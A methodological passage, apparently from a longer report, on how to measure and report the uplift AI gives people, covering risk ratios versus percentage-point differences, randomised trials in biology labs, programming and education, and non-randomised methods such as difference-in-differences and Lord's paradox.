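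All of them also concern parts of a protocol. No participant produced a complete one, so the difference for complete protocols was zero. To illustrate the effect on complete protocols, suppose for simplicity, though unrealistically, that a protocol passes each of the 18 checks independently and with the same probability. The chance of passing them all would be 0.7% at 4.3 failures and about one in 120 million at 11.6. The ratio would then be around 900,000 and the difference 0.7 percentage points. At the company's threshold of 1.8 failures, the chance would be 15%.

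The threshold of 1.8 is also a limit on performance rather than uplift, so specialists who could write a good protocol unaided would meet it even if the model added nothing.

Anthropic has stated uplift in AI research as a ratio. It asked 18 of its technical staff how much Claude Opus 4.5 increased their productivity, and one of its conditions for ruling out a dangerous level of research ability was a median estimate below 3×. The system card, however, reports the answers as percentage improvements, with a median of 100% and a mean of 220%. An improvement of 100% means twice the output, so the median was 2×, below the threshold. The mean was 3.2×, which would have exceeded it, but a reader who took 220% to mean 2.2× would not notice.

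Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, instead assesses whether AI has caused a sustained 2× acceleration in the company's AI progress. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 uses the same factor, and neither card finds such an acceleration. Ratios suit speed, which has no obvious maximum, but doubling the speed of one task does not double the speed of the whole project. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI doubles coding speed, the project takes 75% as long, which makes it 1.33 times as fast.

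For biological risk, the Fable and Mythos card gives experts' ratings of the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4. The biology experts' median was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. A 4 means it offers rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The scale only ranks levels of help, so a 4 does not mean twice as much help as a 2, and the ratings can't be converted into a difference in success rates.

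If developers always published both groups' scores, readers could convert most other results themselves. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar reporting standard for benchmark tests of models. Developers would report average or maximum scores, measures of uncertainty and, where people served as a comparison, those people's scores.

### Why decisions about risk need differences

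Suppose one kind of fraud has 100,000 victims a year and another has 100. A model that increases both by 5% adds 5,000 victims of the first and 5 of the second. If each victim loses about the same amount, the first increase does a thousand times as much harm. Even doubling the rarer fraud would add only 100 victims, although it sounds much worse than a 5% rise.

A smaller increase in probability can matter more if the harm is more severe. A rise of 0.01 percentage points in the chance of an event that would kill a million people adds 100 expected deaths. To compare this with a more common harm, a regulator has to multiply each difference in probability by the damage. Multiplying a risk ratio by the damage would not give expected deaths, because the ratio doesn't include how likely the event was to begin with.

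*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* documents that other industries also set limits in absolute terms. US aviation guidance allows no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. The UK's nuclear regulator considers a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant unacceptable above 100 in a million and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. A rule that only forbade doubling the risk would treat an increase from 0.4 to 0.8 in a million the same as one from 60 to 120 in a million, although the first stays within the broadly acceptable range and the second crosses the upper limit.

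### Applying a result to people with another starting level

The argument for ratios is that they sometimes carry over better from the people in a trial to the people a decision concerns. Suppose access to a model raises the success rate in a trial from 5% to 17%, and a government wants to predict how often a group that now succeeds 1% of the time would succeed with the model. Adding 12 points gives 13%, multiplying by the risk ratio gives 3.4%, and applying the odds ratio gives 3.8%. For a group that starts at 60%, the same three methods give 72%, an impossible 204%, and 85%. The odds ratio never produces an impossible rate, but its prediction can still be wrong.

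The best prediction depends on how the model helps. For example, a task might require both a good protocol and the skill to carry it out. Suppose the model raises the share of people who find a good protocol from 20% to 60%, whatever their skill. If 10% of novices could carry out a good protocol, their success rate rises from 2% to 6%. If 50% of technicians could, theirs rises from 10% to 30%. The risk ratio is 3 for both groups, but the difference is 4 percentage points for novices and 20 for technicians. Someone who added the novices' 4 points to the technicians' baseline would predict a success rate of 14% and badly underestimate the danger.

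A model might instead turn one in five of the attempts that would have failed into successes. A group that starts at a 5% success rate then reaches 24%, and a group that starts at 60% reaches 68%. The ratio of failure rates is 0.8 for both groups, but the difference and the ratio of success rates change from one group to the other. An analyst who has results for several groups can check which measure varies least among them. With only one group, the analyst has to choose a measure by judging how the model helps.

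An analyst can also use a ratio to apply a study's result to a new setting, then convert it into a difference for the decision. If a risk ratio of 3 holds for attackers who make 1,000 attempts a year and now succeed in 0.1% of them, the model adds two successful attacks a year. If they now succeed in 10%, it adds 200. Without an estimate of the attackers' present success rate, the government cannot tell from the ratio which of these to expect.

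## What have randomised trials of AI assistance found?

Randomised trials of AI assistance have produced very different results. Novices with AI scored much higher on written biology questions but had no clear advantage in laboratory work. Experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI in early 2025, and university students who were offered an AI assistant got slightly lower grades. Differences in the tasks and participants explain some of this variation. The rest may come from choices that random assignment did not control, such as dropping out, holding back certain tasks or ignoring the tool.

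### Novices in a laboratory

The largest trial in a physical laboratory ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked on five tasks without technical instruction from staff. Three of the tasks formed a core sequence that models the work of producing a virus, though the virus used in the trial does not cause disease.

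Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core sequence. Two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher success rate. The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. If the true success rate without AI is 6.6%, the data are about equally compatible with AI lowering it to 1.6% and raising it to 17%.

Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the sequence, and chose a sample large enough to give a 90% chance of detecting a gap that wide. Specialists and experienced forecasters, surveyed separately, predicted 12% and 27% for the same two groups. Both sets of predictions were too high. At the internet group's actual success rate of 6.6%, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 12%, and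 even a tripling of the odds had only a 73% chance of being detected.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. This analysis was post hoc, meaning they had not planned it in advance. It assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are somewhat similar, so the tasks with many successes help to estimate the effect on those with few. It gives a risk ratio of 1.42 for a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that range and an 85.5% probability that it is above 1. The upper limit matches the one for the core sequence by coincidence.

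Hong and colleagues conclude that AI probably gave a modest benefit and that an average effect above 2.6-fold is unlikely. The benefit is plausible but not established, because the interval extends down to 0.74. The 2.6-fold limit applies to an average over tasks, for novices with four hours of training using models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

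The AI group also seemed to get further. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps in total, and at 21 of them a larger share of the AI group had got that far. This is weaker evidence than 21 out of 22 independent comparisons would be, because the steps within a task follow one another, so a few people who went further would put their group ahead at several steps. When they modelled each task separately, the probability that AI helped people progress ranged from 81% to 96%.

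### Counting only the people who attended

The clearest difference on a single task was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The P value, which is the probability of seeing a lead at least this large if AI made no difference, was 0.059, just above the usual limit of 0.05 for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues then looked only at people who attended regularly, generally at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Among these, 51 of 64 succeeded with AI and 40 of 64 without it, and the P value fell to 0.025.

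Random assignment makes the full groups comparable on average, but the people who keep attending may not be comparable. Suppose each group has 50 able people, of whom 80% succeed, and 50 strugglers, of whom 40% succeed, and that AI has no effect on success. Both groups then have a success rate of 60%. Now suppose 20 strugglers in the AI group miss too many sessions because the chatbot's mistakes frustrate them, while 20 able people in the internet group miss too many because the work bores them. For simplicity, assume that missing sessions changes nobody's result.

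| Group | Regular attenders | Successes among them | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 50 able, 30 strugglers | 40 + 12 = 52 | 65% |
| Internet only | 30 able, 50 strugglers | 24 + 20 = 44 | 55% |

AI now appears to add 10 percentage points even though it has no effect, and the problem is hard to notice because the groups have equal numbers of absentees. An analyst who knew which participants were struggling could correct for it, but researchers often haven't measured the traits that matter.

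In the real trial, the absentees in the two groups don't look very different. Restricting the analysis to attenders removed 13 people from the AI group and 12 from the internet group, and the published rates imply that two of those removed from each group had succeeded at cell culture. Removing them widened the gap between the groups from about 14 to 17 percentage points, but the risk ratio hardly changed, from 1.25 to 1.28. So the statistically significant result comes from an effect of nearly the same size as before the restriction. An independent committee that did not know who had AI decided who counted as an attender. This kept the researchers from choosing a convenient sample, but it could not correct for any bias from participants' own choices about whether to attend.

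The significance is also fragile because Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit. A two-sided test, which can also detect harm, would double the attenders' P value to about 0.05. The researchers also tested four tasks without adjusting for the number of tests. If AI had no effect and the four tests were independent, at least one would be significant about 19% of the time.

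### The same question at a computer

Zhang and colleagues found the much larger effect discussed in the previous section, an odds ratio of 4.16, when novices answered biology questions and wrote code at a computer. Their study was only partly a randomised trial. Ten people without a science background alternated between working with and without AI from task to task. The researchers randomly assigned another 47 people, who had scientific backgrounds and programming experience, to one of the two conditions, and most of them did one long task each. Alternation lets researchers compare each person with themselves, but it can mislead if one condition happens to include more of the harder questions.

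Zhang and colleagues also compared the novices with experts who had the internet but no AI on four tests. The novices with AI did better on three of them. On questions about human pathogens, for example, they scored 41.3% and the experts 31.0%. The experts did better on molecular biology, 32.5% to 25.3%. Some of the novices' lead may come from extra time, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the study was designed to give novices ample time. No expert used AI, so the comparison can't be used to estimate how much AI would add to an expert's performance.

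The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On molecular biology, AI alone scored 49.2%, almost twice as much as novices with AI. On LAB-Bench, a test of skills for biology research, AI alone scored 60.5% and novices with AI scored 42.2%. Many novices would have done better by submitting a model's answer unchanged. Most novices (83%) tried to check the answers, which helps only if they can tell right answers from wrong ones, and about half expressed uncertainty when different models disagreed.

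Novices with AI scored 27.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, compared with 21.1% for the best model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model helps on open-ended questions. But the team stopped collecting data on this test early because a few participants had found questions from it posted in full online, so the novices' lead is weak evidence.

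Ben-Michael, Greiner, Imai and colleagues made a similar three-way comparison in court in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2024). In their trial in Wisconsin, a judge saw an algorithm's assessment of the defendant's risk before deciding on bail in randomly chosen cases. The assessments did not make the judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate, and the algorithm's decisions alone would have been less accurate than the judge's. This comparison is harder to make than one on exam questions, because if the judge imposes cash bail, nobody learns how the defendant would have behaved if released without it. The algorithm's error rate can therefore only be estimated as a range.

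### Why the two biology trials differ

Part of the disagreement could be chance. The computer-based trial's odds ratio of 4.16 would raise the laboratory trial's 6.6% to about 23%, a risk ratio of 3.4, which is outside the laboratory trial's interval. But the lower limit of the computer-based estimate, an odds ratio of 2.63, would raise it to only about 16%, a risk ratio of 2.4, which is inside that interval.

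Another possible reason is that laboratory work depends on manual skills that are hard to learn from text, though the results for individual tasks don't fit this explanation very well. Both groups in the laboratory trial did name YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. But AI seemed to help most with cell culture, which takes careful handling. It helped little with molecular cloning, partly because participants had to choose DNA fragments and reagents and the models often suggested the wrong ones. The models' mistakes on specialised questions may therefore matter as much as the participants' lack of manual skill.

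The laboratory participants also had eight weeks and unlimited attempts, whereas even the longest tasks in the computer-based trial allowed only 13 hours. Someone in the laboratory trial using only the internet could make a mistake, watch a video and try again the next day. The AI group mastered cell culture about six days earlier on average, so a test after the first week might have shown a large difference in success. By the eighth week, many in the internet group had caught up.

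The participants differed too. Some participants in the computer-based trial had experience testing language models or writing prompts for them. Everyone in the laboratory trial had the same four-hour introduction, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Safeguards probably don't explain the difference in results. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, while participants in the computer-based trial did better despite safeguards, and about 90% of them showed no sign of trouble getting past these.

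### Programmers who avoid working without AI

The research organisation METR ran a trial from February to June 2025 in which experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer on tasks for which they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%; METR, 2026). The trial covered 246 tasks, according to Domenic, one of the participants. The programmers worked on their own projects, and each worked both with and without access to AI, because random assignment decided task by task whether they could use it. The result was surprising at the time, but the tools tested are now well over a year old.

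METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It covered more than 800 tasks and 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. The returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero. METR reports these changes as a "speedup" of −18% and −4%, where the minus sign means less time.

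METR considers these estimates unreliable because many programmers no longer want to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part told METR they were holding back tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One programmer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20.

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours by hand. AI would save 1 hour on six of them and 6 hours on each of the other four, for a total of 30 hours out of 100. If the programmer keeps three of the four tasks on which AI helps most out of the trial, the remaining seven would take 70 hours by hand, and AI would save 12 of those. The trial would measure a saving of 17% instead of 30%. That estimate would be correct for the tasks the programmer submitted, because random assignment still makes a fair comparison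 among them, but it would understate the saving across all of the programmer's work.

Random assignment protects less well against bias when programmers abandon tasks after learning that they cannot use AI. Some of METR's participants were less likely to finish tasks when AI was not allowed, and one finished none of them. If people give up on the hardest of these tasks, the ones they finish without AI are easier than those they finish with it, which makes AI look slower than it is. Leaving out unfinished tasks has the same effect as leaving out absentees in the laboratory trial.

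METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound on the true benefit. That is reasonable when considering only the missing tasks and programmers, but other problems make the size of the benefit hard to judge. Some participants wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other, so the times being compared may not cover the same amount of work. Some worked on an unrelated task while an AI agent was running and had trouble saying how long each task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part.

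METR is therefore changing the design. Shorter and more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, might persuade people to follow the rules. Researchers could also set the tasks themselves, which would stop participants from holding back the ones where AI helps most, but programmers would no longer be doing their ordinary work. A third option is to assign each programmer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would reduce bias in which tasks participants submit, but it would make recruitment harder, since half of them would have to give up AI entirely. It would also make effects harder to detect, because programmers differ greatly in speed and the trial could no longer compare each programmer's speed with and without AI.

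METR also plans to use questionnaires and records of ordinary work, which raise the problems of non-randomised comparison discussed in the next section. *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers*, from VibecodedThis, reports that technical workers in a METR survey from early 2026 said AI made their work 1.6 to 2.1 times as valuable. That is a much larger benefit than either trial found, but respondents had to guess what their work would have been worth without AI. METR's first trial showed that programmers' own estimates of their speed can be quite unreliable.

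### An assistant that most students ignored

In autumn 2025 the University of Maryland gave some of its students an AI study assistant that drew on materials their instructors had chosen. Playtech's *AI la facultate*, an article on a Romanian technology site, reports that the trial covered 2,379 students and 30 instructors, and that researchers randomly assigned the instructors to teach with or without the assistant. Students with access finished with grades 2.88 points lower on a 100-point scale than students without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only 14.63% of the students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40% of those users had a single session.

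If the offer affected grades only through use of the assistant, the division described in the first section gives the users' average loss:

2.88 ÷ 0.1463 ≈ 20 points

A loss of that size could turn a good grade into a failing one. Many of these students opened the assistant only once, which makes such a large effect hard to believe and suggests that at least part of the 2.88 points had another cause.

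Chance is one possible explanation, because the trial was smaller than its number of students suggests. All the students of one instructor share that instructor's teaching and grading, and only 30 instructors were randomly assigned. Suppose that each group had 15 instructors and that average grades varied between instructors with a standard deviation of 5 points. Chance alone could then produce a difference of 3 or 4 points in either direction, even with thousands more students per instructor.

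Among 1,353 students enrolled in the same courses, grades were 4.12 points lower with access, a statistically significant difference that makes chance a less likely explanation. Comparing within courses removes differences between subjects such as chemistry and history, but not between instructors who teach the same course. The result is also even harder to explain, because if students in those courses used the assistant at the same rate, the users alone would have had to lose an average of about 28 points to produce it.

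The offer may also have affected students who never opened the assistant. Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026), the university's own account, reports that students with access were much less active on the course website, and that they may have gone to fewer office hours and spent less time with instructors and peers. Instructors who introduce an assistant might offer less help in person, or students might take the university's tool as permission to use ChatGPT, which they could already open. If users lost 5 points each, they would account for 0.7 of the 2.88 points, and the other students must have lost about 2.5 points each. That is more believable than users losing 20 points each, but the trial's results don't show which explanation is right. Comparing the same instructors' grades from earlier terms would help show whether the two groups already differed.

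The trial gives a university no reason to expect better grades from offering this assistant to everyone. It provides much weaker evidence about what happens to students who study with AI regularly.

How students use AI may matter more than whether they have it. Of the 3,460 requests to Maryland's assistant, 73.8% sought answers, explanations or solutions, and only 0.7% asked for feedback on work students had already done. Playtech contrasts this with a trial of 194 physics students at Harvard, who each took one lesson with an AI tutor and one in an active-learning class. The tutor led students through the material in stages and responded to their work. Students' median score afterwards was 4.5 points with the tutor and 3.5 in class, and they spent less time on the lesson with the tutor. However, the Harvard trial tested students after single lessons, while the Maryland study measured grades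 over a whole term.

In *Guidance Over Adoption*, Gallegos tested AI use and guidance separately in a Chilean econometrics course. Encouraging students to use an AI assistant before the midterm exam did not raise their scores. Guidance on how to use it raised performance on the final exam by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between students, and raised the probability of passing by 12 percentage points.

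Teachers' use of AI can also affect students. In a Turkish trial with 193 teachers, described in The Hechinger Report's *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, students found their classes less interesting when their teachers had access to a customised assistant. Average achievement did not change, but achievement fell among students whose teachers had been getting weaker results before the trial. Outside examiners set the tests, so differences in teachers' grading cannot explain the fall, though they might at Maryland. The other teachers could use any AI they liked, so the trial estimated what the customised assistant added to tools already in use.

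### Contamination, expectations, updates and skill

The specialists whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed worry about contamination, which occurs when members of the comparison group use AI against the rules. They suggest blocking AI sites on participants' devices, monitoring use and keeping the groups apart. Separation also stops people with AI from passing on what they learn. After the study, researchers can let participants admit to breaking the rules without penalty, then leave out their results.

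The laboratory trial used most of these precautions. Its organisers supplied laptops that blocked known AI tools, put the groups in separate rooms and asked about AI use in an exit survey. Four of the 76 people in the internet group reported occasional AI use, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions. If 40 had used AI, leaving them out could have biased the result, because it would have removed people from only one group. The analyst would then do better to keep everyone and adjust for the smaller difference in AI use between the groups, as described in the first section.

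A bonus for good results encourages participants to try as hard as real users would, but it also makes contamination more likely by giving the comparison group a reason to cheat. Zhang and colleagues paid most participants in their written tasks by the hour with no performance bonus, which probably reduced cheating but may also have reduced effort.

Expectancy effects arise because participants know whether they have AI and may work harder, or give up sooner, as a result. There is no convincing placebo for a chatbot. The interviewees' partial remedy is to keep assessors from knowing who had AI. In the laboratory trial, two couriers who took no part in the assessment collected the samples under code names and mixed the two groups' samples together. This prevents assessors from favouring one group but does not address participants' expectations. Whether those expectations count as a bias depends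 on the purpose of the trial. An employer can reasonably include staff enthusiasm in the benefit, since it comes with the software, but a researcher measuring what the model itself contributes would need to exclude it.

Models may also change during a study. If a provider updates the model for everyone at once, the comparison between groups remains fair, but the result applies to a changing product. If some participants receive the update before others, they are no longer testing the same version. The interviewees want providers to guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study, label every version clearly and give researchers secure access to saved copies.

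Both biology trials instead added new models as they came out. Hong and colleagues added GPT-5 on day 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, which left participants little time to benefit from either. Zhang and colleagues added Claude Opus 4 halfway through and found no significant effect on the results, but only 11% of participants used it. Keeping the same model throughout would have given a clearer answer about that model, but it would have made the trials less like ordinary use, in which people switch to better models when they can.

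Skill with AI varies between participants too. Researchers can test for it when recruiting, train everyone beforehand, divide people by experience and randomise within each level, or adjust for skill in the analysis. These steps matter most in small trials, where one group could end up with most of the experienced users by chance. Training also changes what the trial estimates, because the result is then what AI adds for people with that training.

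Participants in the laboratory trial received the same training, but their use of the models ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Heavier users were not significantly more successful at cell culture. Heavier use may still have helped, since people may have turned to the models most when they were stuck.

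## How can groups with different starting levels be compared without randomisation?

Researchers often can't randomise access to AI because people have already chosen whether to use it. If there is a record of how everyone performed beforehand, researchers can use it to estimate how the users would have done without AI. In the firm described in the first section, employees who chose an assistant averaged 70 on a test and the others averaged 50, but the users would have averaged 62 without the assistant, so the true uplift was 8 points. Suppose the firm had also tested everyone before the assistant arrived, and the future users averaged 58 and the others 46. Different methods produce different estimates of the uplift from these four averages.

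### Gains, adjustment and matching

The simplest method compares gains. A gain score is a person's final score minus the same person's starting score, and the estimate is the difference between the groups' average gains:

(70 − 58) − (50 − 46) = 12 − 4 = 8

Comparing gains gives the correct uplift here, 8 points, because the users would have gained 4 points without the assistant, as the others did. The method assumes that both groups would have gained equally without AI. If the users had been learning faster and would have reached 65 unaided, the true uplift would be 5 points, but comparing gains would still give 8.

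Regression adjustment uses the starting score to predict the final one. The analyst fits the equation

final score = a + b × starting score + d × (1 for users, 0 for others)

where d is the estimated uplift and b is the slope. If b is 0.5, two people in the same group who started 10 points apart finish 5 points apart on average. Non-users who started at 58, which is 12 points above their group's average, would then finish at about 50 + 0.5 × 12 = 56. The users finished at 70, so the estimate is 14 points. The general formula is

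d = difference in final averages − b × difference in starting averages = 20 − 0.5 × 12 = 14

The key assumption is that, among people with the same starting score, those who chose the assistant would have done as well without it as those who didn't choose it. The analyst can add other traits to the equation, such as experience or job title, but only if they were measured. The assumption is false in this firm because the users would have reached 62 without help, while the equation predicts 56. This makes the estimate of the assistant's effect 6 points too high.

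Matching relies on the same assumption but doesn't require a straight-line relationship. The analyst pairs each user with a non-user who had a similar starting score, then averages the differences within pairs. This requires overlap, meaning that both groups include people with similar starting scores. If all the users started above 70 and everyone else below 50, there would be no pairs. Overlap matters for regression adjustment too, because a regression would still produce an estimate by extending its line into a range with no data.

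### Difference-in-differences

Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in the untreated group from the change in the treated group:

(users after − users before) − (others after − others before)

When the same people take one test before and one after, this method is the same calculation as comparing gains and also gives 8. Unlike comparing gains, it also works with many time periods and with groups whose members change, such as successive classes at a school.

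The key assumption of difference-in-differences is parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the intervention. The groups can start at very different levels, because a lasting advantage is present both before and after the intervention and so cancels out. Anything that affects both groups equally, such as an easier test, also cancels out. However, a pay rise would not cancel out if only the intervention group received it in the month the intervention began.

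Whether the parallel-trends assumption holds also depends on the scale. When groups start at different levels and their outcomes are changing, their trends can be parallel in units or in percentages, but not in both. Suppose that, without AI, one group's monthly output would rise from 10 to 11 and another's from 40 to 44. Both would grow by 10%, but the first by 1 unit and the second by 4. If the second group uses AI and it has no effect, difference-in-differences on the raw numbers would give an estimated effect of 3 units, while on percentage changes it would correctly give zero.

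### Lord's paradox

In *A Paradox in the Interpretation of Group Comparisons* (1967), the psychologist Frederic Lord showed that comparing groups' average changes and comparing people who started at the same level can lead to different conclusions, even when nothing seems to have changed. In his example, a university wants to know how its dining hall food affects students' weight, and whether the effect differs between men and women. The average weight of each group is the same in June as it was in September, so one statistician concludes that the effect does not differ. Another compares men and women who weighed the same in September, finds that the men were heavier on average by June, and concludes that the effect does differ.

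Suppose two departments take a test in January and again in June, and only the stronger one has an AI assistant between the tests. The weaker department averages 40 both times and the stronger averages 60 both times. Within each department, the slope of June scores on January scores is 0.5. Comparing gains gives an estimated effect of 0 − 0 = 0 for the assistant, while regression adjustment gives 20 − 0.5 × 20 = 10.

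The 10-point difference comes from comparing people who scored 50 in January. Those in the weaker department were 10 points above its average, and in June they average 45. Those in the stronger department were 10 points below its average, and in June they average 55. Matching would pair these people and also give 10. Both calculations are correct, and testing more people would not change either result.

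Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, argued in *Lord's Paradox Revisited* (2016) that the right answer depends on what causes what. In Lord's story, sex affects starting weight, and both affect final weight. Both statisticians were correct, but they measured different effects. The first measured the total effect of sex on weight gain, which is zero, and the second measured only the effect that does not pass through starting weight, which is not zero. Pearl also considered a version in which students of different weights tend to eat in different halls with different diets. In that version, starting weight influences both diet and final weight, so it is a confounder and the analyst should adjust for it.

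Paul Holland and Donald Rubin argued in *On Lord's Paradox* (1983) that each statistician's answer depends on an assumption the data cannot test. Every student ate the university's food, so the data contain no information about what the students would have weighed on another diet. The first statistician is right if each student's weight would have stayed the same on the other diet. The second is right if final weight on that diet would have had the same straight-line relationship with starting weight for men and women. Pearl's diagrams help an analyst reason about which assumption to make, but drawing the right diagram still requires knowledge of the students and the food.

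Stephen Senn, a medical statistician, replied to Pearl in *Rothamsted Statistics Meets Lord's Paradox* (2018) that with two halls that each serve one diet, any other difference between the halls looks like an effect of the diet, however many students eat there. The two departments have the same problem, because a new manager in one could account for any difference between them.

### Luck in the starting score

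A slope below 1 often comes from regression to the mean. People with unusually high or low scores tend to score closer to the average next time, because the luck behind an extreme score usually doesn't repeat.

Suppose a firm gives an assistant to the quarter of its staff with the lowest scores. The whole staff averages 50, the lowest quarter 30 and the rest about 56.7. If the slope of later scores on earlier ones is 0.5 and the assistant has no effect, the lowest quarter will rise to 40 next time and the rest will fall to about 53.3. A before-and-after comparison of the lowest quarter would wrongly give an effect of 10 points. Comparing the two groups' gains would give an even larger error, 10 − (−3.3) = 13.3 points. Regression adjustment correctly gives zero, because the firm chose people by the same score that the analyst adjusts for.

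In the two departments, adjustment may be the method that fails. Suppose they differ in lasting skill, the assistant has no effect, and half of the variance in scores within each department is luck. The luck alone produces a slope of 0.5. Among people who scored 50 in January, those in the weaker department were probably lucky and those in the stronger department were probably unlucky. Matching them treats people of different skill as equals, so the adjusted difference of 10 points is entirely error.

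Adjusting for a noisy starting score removes only part of the difference between the groups at the start. If luck makes up half of the variance within each group, half of the 20-point gap in skill remains. If luck makes up a fifth, 4 points remain. Averaging several earlier tests reduces the problem. An analyst who knows how much of the variance is luck can also correct the slope by dividing it by the share due to skill. Here, dividing 0.5 by 0.5 gives a slope of 1, which brings the estimate back to zero. Value-added models, which rate teachers by their pupils' adjusted scores, face the same difficulty.

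### Reporting a range

An analyst who can't tell which story is true can report what each would imply. Rohde and Hazlett (2023), in *Causal progress with imperfect placebo treatments and outcomes*, propose a method that, in the simplest case, comes down to

uplift = difference in final averages − m × difference in starting averages

Here m is the difference the groups would have had at the end without AI, divided by their difference at the start. Each value of m is an assumption about that counterfactual.

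| m | Without AI, the starting gap would have | Uplift, two departments | Uplift, firm with 70 and 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | vanished | 20 | 20 |
| 0.5 | halved (adjustment with a slope of 0.5) | 10 | 14 |
| 1 | stayed the same (gains, parallel trends) | 0 | 8 |
| 1.25 | grown by a quarter | −5 | 5 |

If the analyst can defend only a range of 0.5 to 1.25, the uplift in the firm is between 5 and 14 points, so the assistant helped. In the two departments, the uplift is between −5 and 10 points, so it is unclear whether the assistant helped or hurt.

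Rohde and Hazlett tried their method on a US job-training programme whose effect a randomised experiment had already measured. Using non-experimental data and assumptions they considered reasonable, they obtained a range that contained the experimental result. This is encouraging, although the result was already well known when they chose the assumptions.

### Pupils who chose to use AI

Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, applied difference-in-differences to 26,811 secondary pupils in a county in central China, using records that covered 30 months. In June 2025 about 80% of the pupils reported that they had started using generative AI, and they gave the month in which they began. For each starting month, the researchers calculated

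effect = (users' average change since the month before they started) − (never-users' average change over the same months)

and then averaged the results over all the starting months. Six to ten months after pupils started, their homework scores were 18% higher than they would otherwise have been, as a share of the average score without AI. Homework that used to take 64 minutes took about 45. But scores on monthly exams, which pupils sat without AI, were 20% lower.

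Straight Arrow's *Is AI helping students learn* (2026) presents the 18% and 20% as changes that took place while AI use rose from almost nothing to 80%, but the study did not make a before-and-after comparison. Strömberg and colleagues estimate that AI had lowered the average exam score of all pupils in the county by 9.9% by June 2025. That figure is smaller because a fifth of the pupils had never used AI and many others had only just begun.

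Lord's paradox hardly matters in this study. Before they started using AI, users scored only about 0.2% higher on exams than never-users, so any value of m from 0 to 1.25 changes the estimate by at most a quarter of a percentage point. The groups were also similar in sex, family income and other recorded traits. The greater danger is that something else in pupils' lives changed when they began using AI. A pupil who loses interest in school might give their homework to a chatbot and also stop revising.

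Strömberg and colleagues answer that very few pupils' scores fall this much without AI. Only five non-users' scores dropped by more than 20% over six months. In 2022 and 2023, when hardly anyone used AI, most pupils who lost interest would still have been non-users, so their falls would have shown up in that group. Loss of interest is therefore very unlikely to explain the whole effect, though it could explain a small part. If the users' scores would have fallen by 3% anyway, the effect of AI would be 17%.

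The starting dates are weaker evidence, because pupils had to recall them. Teachers told them to check when they had registered with each AI tool, but nobody verified the answers. The researchers argue that pupils did not date their first use too late, because scores did not begin to diverge before the reported dates. However, light use at first might have had no visible effect on scores. Some pupils may have reported the month they came to rely on AI, in which case the estimate would describe heavier use than "starting to use AI" suggests.

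Users might also have affected the comparison group, for example if teachers wrote easier exams once many pupils were struggling. On county-wide exams, where every school used the same papers, the estimated fall was about 23%. Never-users' scores were not significantly related to the share of AI users in their class.

For the entrance exams to high school and college, which each pupil sits only once or twice, the researchers used two of the methods above. After regression adjustment for an earlier exam score, AI users scored 5% to 6% below non-users. Difference-in-differences, starting from each pupil's last monthly exam before using AI, gave a loss of 7%. The results are similar because the groups started almost level. Among pupils who had used AI for at least two years, difference-in-differences gave much larger losses, 24% on the high-school exam and 18% on the college exam. These larger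 losses may partly reflect which pupils had used AI that long, since the strongest third of pupils started using it two to three months earlier than the weakest third and also lost more on the monthly exams.

The effects are extremely large. A 20% fall equals 1.4 standard deviations of the monthly average, which would move a typical pupil to about the 8th percentile if scores follow a bell curve. The fall looks bigger on this scale because averages over seven to nine subjects vary less than scores in one subject. In mathematics alone, scores fell by 22%, or 0.84 standard deviations. According to Straight Arrow, the study had not yet been peer reviewed.

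A randomised trial with nearly 1,000 Turkish pupils supports the direction of the result. Pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower on a later exam than pupils who had only a textbook. Pupils whose AI tutor gave hints instead of answers did about as well as the textbook group.

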